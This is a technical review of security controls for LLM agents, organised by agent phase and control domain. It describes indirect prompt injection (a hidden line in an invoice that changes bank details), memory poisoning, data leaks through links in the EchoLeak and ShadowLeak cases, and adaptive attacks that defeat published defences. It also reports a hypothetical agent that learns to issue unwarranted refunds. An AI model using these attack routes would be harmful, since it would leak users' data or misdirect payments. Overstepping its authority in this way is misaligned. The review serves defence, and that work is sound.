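# Security controls for LLM agents: which apply to perception, planning, tool use and self-evaluation, and where existing frameworks fall short

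## What does an LLM agent do, and what is a security control?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, the text that should come next. An LLM agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A tool can be almost anything a program can operate, such as a web search, a database, a command line, an email account or a bank transfer. Companies use agents to write software, sort customer requests and handle purchasing.

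An LLM agent acts on its own answer, reads the result and acts again, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that text that tricks a chatbot may produce a misleading reply, while the same text can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or send out private data. The damage can also outlast the task if the agent's stored state is corrupted. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers, lists such corruption among the field's emerging concerns.

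Agents also differ from ordinary business software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of processing invoices when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone. Conventional software stops because the case falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it process the invoices, and try to pay for it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a contract.

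### The loop

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input (the prompt) and runs the tools the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a final message, which ends the turn.

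Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same process as a formula. At step *t* the model *f* produces an action

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

where *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and what came back from each, and *M*ₜ is the agent's memory. The tilde means that the action is a sample from a probability distribution, so identical inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. Everything to the right of the bar can affect what the agent does next. An attacker who can write into any of it, even by way of a web page that a tool happens to fetch, has some influence over the next action.

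At a hypothetical company, the accounts-payable department, which pays the bills, runs an agent with access to the invoice mailbox, supplier records, a payment tool and the ledger. A clerk asks the agent to pay the approved invoices due this week.

The agent works in four phases. In perception, it takes in information by opening an email, reading the attached invoice and looking up the supplier's record. In planning, it works out the steps, which here are matching the invoice to a purchase order, confirming the amount and scheduling a transfer to the account on file. In tool use, the model writes a call to the payment tool, with the supplier, sum and account number as arguments, and the harness executes it. In self-evaluation, the agent checks the ledger to judge whether the payment went through as planned, then decides whether to continue, retry or stop.

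One component can handle several of these phases. In the Codex loop, one model plans, requests tools and decides that the work is finished, using the same growing prompt. Anything in the prompt that misled the model during planning may therefore still be there when it judges the result. Qi and colleagues add a fifth stage, learning, in which an agent updates its memory or the model itself. If the model stays fixed, the agent can learn only by updating its memory.

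Memory takes two forms. Within a conversation, the Codex harness resends the history, including earlier tool calls, with each query. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Other memory lasts across tasks and sessions, and Siu and colleagues say it can include user preferences and summaries of past conversations. The accounts-payable agent might keep a note that one supplier always bills in two instalments. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, warns that malicious data in this store can lead to persistent attacks, and that poor separation between users' memories is also a risk.

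### Why the text an agent reads can redirect it

The harness converts the instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice into a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Developers mark the parts, but the markers become tokens in the same sequence. OpenAI (2025), in the documentation of the format for its gpt-oss models, defines five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and ranks them in that order in case their instructions conflict. The model has learned to apply this ranking and can apply it badly.

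Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database cannot interpret that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because LLMs offer no such separation to enforce. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to prefer real instructions, or marking the data as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

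Experiments support this view. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained classifiers to identify the marker from a model's internal activity. They then took text in the style of a model's own reasoning and marked it as user input. In a case study on one open model, the classifiers rated that text as 85 per cent reasoning and 2 per cent user, so the style had outweighed the marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

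Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, and needs no access to the agent. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has patched it.

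An instruction in a document can be legitimate even when it comes from an outsider. If an invoice reads "please pay within 30 days to the account below", the clerk wants the agent to follow it. Siu and colleagues criticise earlier definitions of indirect injection for treating every such instruction as an attack. They define an indirect injection as a case in which an agent follows instructions from a source without the authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A filter cannot determine either condition from the text alone, so one that looks only for suspicious wording will block some honest documents and let some dishonest ones through.

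In the invented example, someone has added a line to one invoice, below the total, in white type on a white background. The writer states that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and asks for the supplier's record to be updated before payment. A clerk who opened the file would see an ordinary invoice, but the agent works from the extracted text, which includes the line. The writer has no password and no access to the company's systems, while the agent can both edit supplier records and send money.

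Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with overly broad access. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

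### Security controls

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs a security failure. The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that secrets stay secret, records stay correct and the system keeps running. One version of the definition explicitly includes management and operational measures, so both encryption and a rule that two people must approve large payments are controls.

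Preventive controls stop failures from happening, for example through an allow list that restricts an agent to approved tools. Detective controls reveal a failure or an attempted attack, for example through a log of every change in an agent's privileges. Limiting controls reduce the harm from failures that aren't prevented, as when an organisation isolates an agent in its own network segment. Corrective controls restore a sound state, for example by rolling a system back to an earlier version or withdrawing a stolen credential. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends measures of all four types. Many measures belong to more than one type. Human approval, for example, can prevent a bad payment and also reveal an attempted fraud.

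Correction cannot undo every action an agent takes. Nobody can recall a disclosed document, and money may be hard to recover once it has left the account. Responders also need to be able to both end an agent's task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave another service holding a valid access token, while revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. For irreversible actions, security has to rely mostly on prevention and limitation.

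### Requests and rules

Some measures that look like controls are only requests to the model. A developer can write "never change a supplier's bank details" into the agent's instructions, and the model will probably comply most of the time. But the model receives that instruction in the same input as the invoice, and may ignore it. OpenAI likewise notes that describing a required output format in the prompt influences the gpt-oss models but doesn't guarantee that they follow it. A developer who needs that guarantee has to enforce the format in the software that generates the output.

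A rule differs from a request because something outside the model enforces it. A payment service that rejects every transfer above a fixed sum does so whatever the prompt or invoice contains. A component like this, which every action must pass through and which can refuse it, is called a policy enforcement point. Codex uses both a request and a rule. Its prompt describes the sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and the network, and the sandbox enforces those restrictions whether or not the model follows the prompt. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own restrictions.

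David C concludes that designers should put more effort into safeguards that do not depend on an LLM, and rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model. The argument is convincing, but a fixed rule can check only what someone thought to specify. The subscription renewal described earlier, for example, would pass a check on vendor and amount. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* advocates combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. OpenAI sensibly limits the role of a reviewing model, which can flag an ambiguous case and recommend escalation but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

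### Five control domains and the kinds of framework

Controls for agents fall into five domains according to what they protect, and their importance varies from phase to phase.

Data protection governs what information an agent may read, store, combine and send out. Combinations matter because an agent that can read sensitive records and send external email can leak those records, even if each permission seemed reasonable on its own.

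An agent has goal integrity if it keeps pursuing the task its user authorised, within the limits set for it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly requires that execution faithfully reflect the user's intent. Siu and colleagues distinguish the overall objective from the individual actions, since an agent can have the right objective and still take a step that does not serve it.

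Execution control determines whether an action may run, with which arguments and in what environment. It includes tool permissions, payment limits and sandboxes.

Agent identity is the verifiable identity under which an agent acts, together with its credentials and its link to a responsible person. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks whether an agent has its own identity, with credentials that give access only to the data and tools it needs. Limiting credentials this way applies least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs.

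Observability is the ability to reconstruct from records what an agent read, decided and did. Records do not block actions by themselves, but without them an investigator could not tell whether the accounts-payable agent changed a bank account because of an instruction from the clerk or an instruction in the invoice.

A control framework is a published, organised set of risks, requirements or controls that people can use to build or check a system. Official work specific to agents is recent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared only in January of that year. Several kinds of framework are now relevant to agents. Risk lists name the main things that can go wrong. Control catalogues set out individual measures, and an organisation selects those that suit its systems. Management-system standards specify how an organisation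 should assign responsibility, assess risk and review its own practice. Government guidance offers advice from public agencies, usually without legal force. Runtime specifications define the formats and checks that software applies while an agent is working, such as how the agent proves its identity to another service.

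## Which control domains apply to each phase?

The four phases and five domains are one way to divide up an agent's security, and published schemes divide it differently. The choice matters because engineers tend to add controls for the parts shown in their diagram, so a phase the diagram leaves out can easily end up without controls.

### How published schemes divide an agent

The agent map in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has four components. Application and perception collects the user's instructions and context such as recently opened documents. The reasoning core, made up of one or more models, turns these into a plan. Orchestration covers the resources the agent uses to carry out the plan, including memory, tools and reference material. Response rendering formats the output for display in the user's application.

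The map lists two risks for agents: disclosure of sensitive data, and "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions, whether accidental or malicious. It also lists three controls. User control requires a person's approval before the agent alters the user's data or acts on the user's behalf. Permissions limit the agent's tools and actions, and observability means logging its actions, tool use and reasoning.

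In a four-phase division, response rendering belongs to tool use because information leaves the agent, but a team that thinks of tools as databases and payment services could overlook it. Agents often write in Markdown, a simple formatting language that a browser or chat window renders as a page. If a compromised agent writes an image link with stolen data in the address, the application can leak that data just by loading the image.

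The SAIF map has no component for self-evaluation. It treats an agent's ability to refine its plan based on earlier results as part of the reasoning core, so designers have no obvious place to ask whether the agent's assessment of its own work can be trusted. The map also has no separate control for identity. Permissions determine what an agent may do, but they do not establish which agent is acting or for whom.

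Qi and colleagues do cover self-evaluation. They attach "assurance hooks", points where a developer can add a control, to the stages of the agent's loop. Validation applies to perception and includes filters on incoming text. Verification applies to planning and tests a plan against the task's constraints. Safeguards such as permission gates and sandboxes apply when the agent acts. Diagnostics apply when the agent reflects on the outcome, and check for anomalies and conflicts with the agent's goals or values. Logging applies throughout.

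This is the closest published match to the four phases, but it also has gaps. The fifth stage, learning, has no hook of its own apart from logging, even though the survey elsewhere calls for safe update rules and expiry dates for sensitive data. Identity has no hook either, and the survey mentions credential limits only under tools in its list of components.

A third scheme, by Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, divides defences into five layers (perception, memory, planning, execution and feedback) and lists the outstanding gaps in each. For example, they found that enforcing constraints across a chain of tools was still fragile at the execution layer, and that agents had trouble with hostile or conflicting input at the feedback layer. Many of the listed defences involve training or designing the model itself, such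 as exposing it to adversarial examples. The scheme has no layer for identity or record-keeping.

That emphasis reflects Su and colleagues' view that agents should not depend solely on access controls and filters, and that safety should emerge from an agent's own ability to anticipate failure and regulate its behaviour. But an agent's reflection can also cause failures. In one of their examples, a customer service agent reflects after each conversation, learns that quick refunds end disputes, and begins to issue refunds in cases that don't warrant them. They call for external vetoes on such changes, which seems right and means that self-evaluation needs controls as well as providing them.

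Other schemes also leave out self-evaluation. *AgentWard* (2026) has five stages: initialization, input, memory, decision and execution. Initialization, its distinctive contribution, is when the agent loads its configuration, plugins and skills. A malicious plugin loaded then is in place before the agent perceives anything. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) has four phases: input processing, decision making, action execution and state update. The last phase saves and restores the system's state, which is useful after a bad decision but does not judge the result.

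### Dividing by what needs protection

Another approach starts from the property that an attack violates. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and labels each family of threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it.

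Five of their properties are specific to agents in general, and they correspond fairly well to the control domains:

- Goal integrity corresponds directly to the control domain of the same name.
- State and knowledge integrity protects observations, memory and retrieved information against unauthorised changes. It falls under data protection, together with the traditional property of confidentiality.
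- Action and authorization integrity requires actions to comply with policy and with the authority the agent has received. Execution control and agent identity share this work.
- Interaction and trust integrity requires the agent to interpret information according to its origin and authority. It draws on data protection, which tracks origins, and on identity, which establishes authority.
- Oversight and accountability requires that people can observe consequential actions, attribute them and stop them. Observability provides the records, while stopping an agent also takes execution control.

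The taxonomy also lists availability and, for agents that control machinery, physical safety, but neither has its own domain among the five. An attacker can threaten availability by trapping an agent in endless replanning that uses up its budget. The natural defence is to limit steps or time, which is a form of execution control.

Labelling boundary and property separately helps distinguish attacks that look alike. Two of the experiments that Baek and colleagues classify exploit messages between agents, but one redirects an agent's behaviour and the other extracts personal information. A designer who knew only the boundary might protect against one and miss the other. However, the taxonomy does not record the order of events. It also places reflection inside reasoning and planning, so it cannot show whether an agent's final check came early enough to prevent harm.

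AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* comes closest to the five domains. Its six dimensions are identity; protection of data, memory and state; audit and logging; controls on the agent and its model; limits on what the agent may do; and orchestration. Goal integrity is not one of them, although AWS asks organisations in the accompanying text to check that highly autonomous agents remain aligned with the original human intent.

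The matrix organizes these dimensions by four levels of autonomy rather than by phase. AWS uses a calendar agent as an example. At the lowest level, the agent can only look for free times, and a person books the meeting. At the second, it books after a person approves. At the third, it books without asking, and at the fourth, it notices that a meeting is needed and arranges it unprompted. The matrix requires more at each level. For instance, an authenticated identity for the agent itself is added only at the third. This is a sensible way to decide how strong a control should be, but it doesn't show where in the agent's loop the control belongs.

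### Twenty controls by phase and domain

None of these schemes maps the five domains to the four phases. The table below combines the schemes, with one example control in each cell. The most important cells are in bold.

| Domain | Perception | Planning | Tool use | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | **Label each input with its source and trust level** | Withhold data that the current request does not need | **Redact sensitive data before a tool sends it out** | Flag unusual changes to memory |
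| Goal integrity | Remove hidden characters and injected commands | **Check the plan against fixed constraints** | Ask whether the user's request or injected text led to the call | **Have a separate model compare the result with the request** |
| Execution control | Allow only read-only tools while the agent gathers information | Limit the plan to an approved list of tools | **Check every call and its arguments outside the model** | End the task at a fixed limit on steps or time |
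| Agent identity | Authenticate the users and services that give instructions | Issue tool permissions that expire | **Act under the agent's own identity, with authority delegated by the user** | Verify the identity of anyone who approves an exception |
| Observability | Record where each input came from | Log the plan and every revision | Log each call with its inputs and outputs | Log each verdict and the evidence for it |

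Lin and colleagues describe the source labels and records, the removal of injected commands, the check on what led to a call, the expiring permissions and the memory monitoring. Google describes withholding unneeded data, and Qi and colleagues describe redaction, the plan check and the gate on tool calls. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer much as a person would, includes approved tools among its deployment controls. AWS describes user and service authentication, delegated authority, verified approvers and time limits. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends logging the generated plan, any replanning and each tool call.

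Three cells in the table adapt controls from other settings. The table applies read-only access to one phase, whereas AWS applies it to an entire low-autonomy agent. Lin and colleagues' system uses a separate judge to examine proposed tool calls before they run, and the table extends this check to finished results. The log of verdicts extends AWS's advice to record an agent's reasoning and human approval decisions. Two of the three controls fall under self-evaluation, which suggests that the published schemes offer little for that phase.

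### How to read the table

Each column lists the controls for one phase, and each row shows how one domain's controls change from phase to phase. Bold marks the cells where we judge that a missing control would do the most damage, but the controls in the other cells are still needed.

Execution control matters most in tool use, because that is when the agent changes something outside itself. AWS's "security box" is a policy enforcement point for all of the agent's interactions with the outside world. Goal integrity matters most in planning, where a false objective can shape every later step, and in self-evaluation, where the agent decides whether to continue. Data protection matters most where information enters and where it leaves.

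Identity and observability controls apply to all four phases. The identity cell for tool use is bold because other systems accept or reject the agent's credentials in that phase, but the agent also needs to identify whose instructions it is reading. Observability has no bold cell because its value comes from a record that connects all four phases.

The phases overlap in practice. Opening an email is a tool call, and its result is a new input, so the agent moves from tool use straight back to perception. Lin and colleagues therefore filter tool output before it joins the model's context, as well as the user's request at the start. An input filter placed only at the user interface would miss most of what an agent reads.

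Some attacks also begin outside the loop or outlast it, through plugins that the agent loads at the start or through its memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which malicious text enters memory in one session and takes effect in another. The write and the later read each look normal, and no single session contains evidence of both. The controls in the observability row therefore have to connect records across sessions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* argues more broadly that deciding where to place a control requires knowing both what failed and when the condition that allowed the failure arose.

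### Why later phases must catch earlier failures

Lin and colleagues filter input because poisoned input corrupts the decisions that follow. They check decisions separately because agents also produce unsafe actions from clean input. That check can be wrong, so the system must still enforce privileges when the tool runs. Since all three layers can fail, the system also needs a way to return to a safe state. Siu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their formal model, in which a violation at one step corrupts the context for later steps, so an action can go wrong even if the step that produced it has no fault.

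Chu offers a proof that controls do not transfer from one part of an agent to another. Chu divides the agent into seven layers, among them memory and tool execution, and assigns each a separate kind of data, such as the numerical vectors in a memory store or the structured responses from a tool. Let *d* be a defence that reads only one layer's data, and *a* an attack that places its malicious content only in another's. Then

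Pr[*d* detects or blocks *a*] = Pr[baseline]

where the baseline is the probability of detection without *d*. The reasoning is short. The defence receives the same input whether or not the attack is present, so it cannot tell the difference.

Chu's result is correct if the attack leaves the defence's input unchanged, but an attack can change that input even when the two involve different kinds of data. For example, poisoned memory can lead an agent to request a different payment, and a payment control receives that request. The control will not recognise the poisoned memory, but it may still refuse the transfer. Chu's argument does establish that a filter on incoming text cannot replace a control on memory or tools. It gives no reason to doubt that a later control can stop the consequences of an earlier failure, which the table assumes.

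Some experimental evidence supports applying controls in several phases. Lin and colleagues ran agents on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, both without an attack and under five types of attack. Among agents that alternate between reasoning and tool use, a common design, 49.2 per cent of attacks succeeded without protection. An external filter on inputs and outputs reduced this only to 45.0 per cent, and a safety policy in the prompt to 38.7 per cent. The four-layer system reduced it to 26.4 per cent, while the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell by one percentage point. These figures are for DeepSeek-V3.2 without its extended reasoning mode, but the pattern was much the same with that mode on.

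A request to the model worked better than a filter at the edge of the system. More than a third of attacks still got through, so the request doesn't amount to an enforced rule, but the result suggests that where a control sits can matter more than whether it is separate from the model.

The layers in the full system also exchange information. For example, when the input filter marks a document as untrusted, the system sends the next tool call to a judge model, even if quick rules alone would normally be enough to approve it. After a confirmed attack, the system restores an earlier state and withdraws the riskiest tools.

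More than a quarter of attacks succeeded against the full system, although Lin and colleagues argue that its four layers are sufficient because each phase has one. Against an agent that builds up a memory of reusable skills, fabricated conversation history still led to unsafe behaviour in about 56 per cent of the runs that counted. In a design where a second agent criticises each action, the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell from 86.5 to 77.9 per cent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the blocking of unsafe completions. Because the tools were simulated and a language model graded the outcomes, the figures are better evidence for the ranking of the defences than for the risk in a real company.

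Even a complete set of limits on actions cannot show that a permitted action is the right one. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) reviews sandboxes, privilege policies and agents that guard other agents, and concludes that such mechanisms "cannot by themselves establish the correctness of an authorized decision". Goal integrity therefore has a bold cell both before and after tool use.

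### The bank-details attack in the table

The invoice with the hidden line enters in perception, where a source label would mark its text as untrusted. A filter for hidden characters would miss the line because it is written in ordinary letters in white type, and a filter for commands might let it through because it reads like news about a supplier. In planning, a rule that bank details may change only after someone has confirmed them with the supplier would expose the extra step. If that fails, a tool-use control has to block the edit to the supplier's record. Checking only the payment would be too late, because the fraudulent account would already be on file. Self-evaluation could fail for the same reason, since the payment would match the altered record, so the judge needs the clerk's original request and the old record. If every check fails, the logs should still let an investigator trace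 the new account number back to the invoice.

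## How is an agent protected from what it reads and remembers?

In perception, an agent takes in material that its user did not write and often cannot check. Untrusted content can arrive through at least six channels:

- Messages, such as emails and support requests, which anyone with the address can send.
- Files, including attachments and the contents of code repositories.
- Web pages, including comments that strangers have posted on them.
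- Tool results, such as search results, error messages and replies from other companies' services.
- Retrieved documents, which the harness finds in a company's store and adds to the prompt because they seem relevant.
- Images, including the screenshots an agent takes when it operates a computer through the screen.

A user's message can also carry untrusted text. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into a request, the model may follow instructions in the email as if the clerk had written them. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists this problem and advises marking pasted text.

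### Labelling sources

A source label records where an input came from, and a trust label records how far the agent may rely on it. The harness should attach both when the input arrives, because it can identify which tool returned the text, while the model receives only the text and its markers.

The harness can pass the label to the model as a marker in the prompt. One such technique, spotlighting, uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text. This is a request in the sense used earlier, because, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out, delimiters work only if the model respects them, and a model without training on the scheme may not. The harness can also keep the label and use it to enforce rules, for example by refusing to let text from an outside email determine where a file goes. Microsoft does both, according to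 PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses spotlighting and has developed FIDES, a system that tracks the flow of information to block indirect injection deterministically. Designs that keep the agent's plan separate from untrusted data build on the same idea.

A wrong role label can be worse than none, because models have learned to rank text by its role, so any text with a privileged label gains influence. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites attacks in which forged role markers made tool output look more privileged than it was, and concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement. A harness therefore has to neutralise any incoming text that imitates its own markers, and it should never place a tool result in the user's part of the prompt for convenience.

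### Training models to rank instructions

Labels have more effect on a model whose developer has trained it to follow a ranking of roles like OpenAI's, known as an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a formula. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Going down the ranking from system to tool,

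*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response lies in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with every higher-ranked instruction, and ignore it otherwise. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in a set format. During training, a second model wrote a conflicting message from a lower-ranked role, tested it on the model being trained, and used the grade to revise it, within a fixed budget. The model being trained then answered the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that followed the ranking. Because a model could score well on many of these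 tasks by refusing everything, some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

The method made GPT-5-Mini considerably more robust. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the share of cases in which it held to the ranking rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Performance declined slightly in other areas. For example, the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent. Its handling of conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve.

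Nearly 12 per cent of the human attacks still worked. The rule also has a gap, because it discards only instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. The hidden line in the invoice is an instruction to update the supplier's record before paying. This doesn't conflict with the clerk's request to pay the approved invoices, so the rule allows the agent to comply. The trained model may well be more cautious than the rule, since it also resisted nearly all the injections in an internal OpenAI test of known attacks on agents. But a developer who relies on ranking should add a standing instruction that no document can change a supplier's bank details, so that the hidden line would conflict with it.

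### Validating and filtering input

Input validation applies fixed rules before the model reads anything. If the input has a known structure, the harness can reject any field that does not have the expected type, length and range. It can do less with free text, but it can still strip invisible characters, remove scripts and compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page. These checks give the same result for the same input, but they cannot judge meaning, so they let through a false claim in an ordinary-looking sentence.

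An injection classifier is a separate model meant to detect injected instructions by their meaning. It scores each piece of incoming text, and the harness blocks or flags anything above a threshold. Developers usually train the classifier on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks or flags more harmless documents.

The quality of the classifier makes a large difference. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with no added safeguards. An older set of safeguards reduced this to 7.6 per cent, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4 per cent. A company that buys "prompt injection protection" therefore learns little about its effectiveness just from knowing that it includes a filter.

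### Keeping material out of the context

Giving the model less data reduces the risk that the agent will follow a malicious instruction or leak a secret, because it can do neither with text it never receives. The harness can pass on only the fields a task needs instead of the whole document, or only the relevant email instead of the whole mailbox.

Secrets such as passwords and access keys should stay out of the prompt. If a developer puts a key in the system message and adds "never reveal this", only the model's compliance protects it. In one test by Guo and colleagues, the system message contained the answer to a maths problem and the user tried to extract it. The model withheld the answer in 96 per cent of cases before the new training and 99 per cent after it. That rate may be enough for a tutoring service, but it is too low for a password that an attacker can request repeatedly. The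 harness can instead hold the key and add it to a tool call after the model has requested the call.

Private data is harder to exclude, because an agent that answers questions about a mailbox has to read the mailbox. Where the work allows it, a developer can separate private data from untrusted text, so that the session that reads outside email has no access to confidential files.

### Memory as stored input

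Most of these controls act when text first arrives. An agent with persistent memory also reads text it stored earlier, which may have come from any source.

Malicious text stored in one session can take effect in another. For example, an agent opens a malicious web page during an ordinary task and saves a note based on it. When a later request makes the note relevant, the memory system adds it to the prompt. By then the note may not show where it came from, and the agent treats it as something it already knows. The attacker does not have to be present when the note is saved or when it is used. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier studies for concentrating on attackers with direct access to the agent or its memory, which would require the user's credentials. It argues that this indirect route through tools deserves more attention.

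*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack, MINJA, that used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory. It planted them in over 95 per cent of attempts and changed the agent's later behaviour in over 70 per cent on most datasets, though largely in idealised conditions. Moderation filters failed to stop it because each entry looked plausible and harmless by itself.

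According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents do better on long tasks when they save a lot to memory and retrieve it readily, but both practices also give an attacker more opportunities. The study also found that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

Four kinds of control can limit the damage:

- Write rules decide what may enter memory. An agent might save a user's stated preferences freely but need approval to save anything from an outside document.
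- Provenance means storing the source, session and date with each entry. The harness can then give an entry from a web page no more trust than the page itself, and an investigator can delete everything that came from a bad source.
- Expiry removes entries after a set time, which shortens the period in which a poisoned one can act. Facts that matter for longer should live in a proper database with its own access rules.
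- Separation gives each user a distinct store, so that one person's poisoned entry cannot reach another's session. A store that a whole team shares needs stricter write rules.

The case for these controls rests more on reasoning than on experiment. The best-tested are checks made when an entry is written to memory. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families and memory designs, found that these checks protect much less well against attacks more complex than simple corruption. Such attacks include corruption built up from several parts and entries that have no effect until a particular context triggers them. A check that examines one new entry at a time is poorly suited to catching either. Provenance and expiry look more promising against these attacks because they do not depend on recognising the attack when it arrives, but they need testing.

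### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) shows how a failure in perception becomes a data leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: an outsider sent an email, Copilot had access to the organisation's internal content, the model followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and the system could send a request outside. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot collected data from beyond the email and encoded it into a request that the attacker could observe.

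The separation of instructions from data failed at the perception stage. Text from an unknown sender entered the same context as confidential documents and could direct what Copilot did with them. This led to a leak because Copilot had broad access to data and an open route for sending it out. Removing any one of the four parts of the attack would have prevented the leak.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In both records, an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service it hosts and reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

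Similar flaws were found before and after this one. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot hide mailbox data in a link that the user then had to click. Amazon fixed a comparable leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. This is more dependable than teaching the model to resist one more kind of email, because it stops data from leaking through links whatever the model has read.

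ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained instructions hidden from view, like the line in the invoice. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, its outgoing request might not appear in the user's browser records or the company's own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

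A defence that stops every attack in a published collection may still fail against an attack designed for it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was an early demonstration. The team used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while performing a user's task. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models.

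The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded against this model 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for the model and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. The model and these figures are long out of date, but the gap between the two rates is still a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured only with old attacks.

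In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to 12 published defences, some against injection and some against users who try to make a model produce harmful content. They ran a loop that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. Depending on the defence, the loop used reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm or gradients. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

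Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Most fell to adaptive attacks more than 90 per cent of the time:

| Defence | How it works | Result with fixed attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | As low as 1% succeed | Over 95% succeed |
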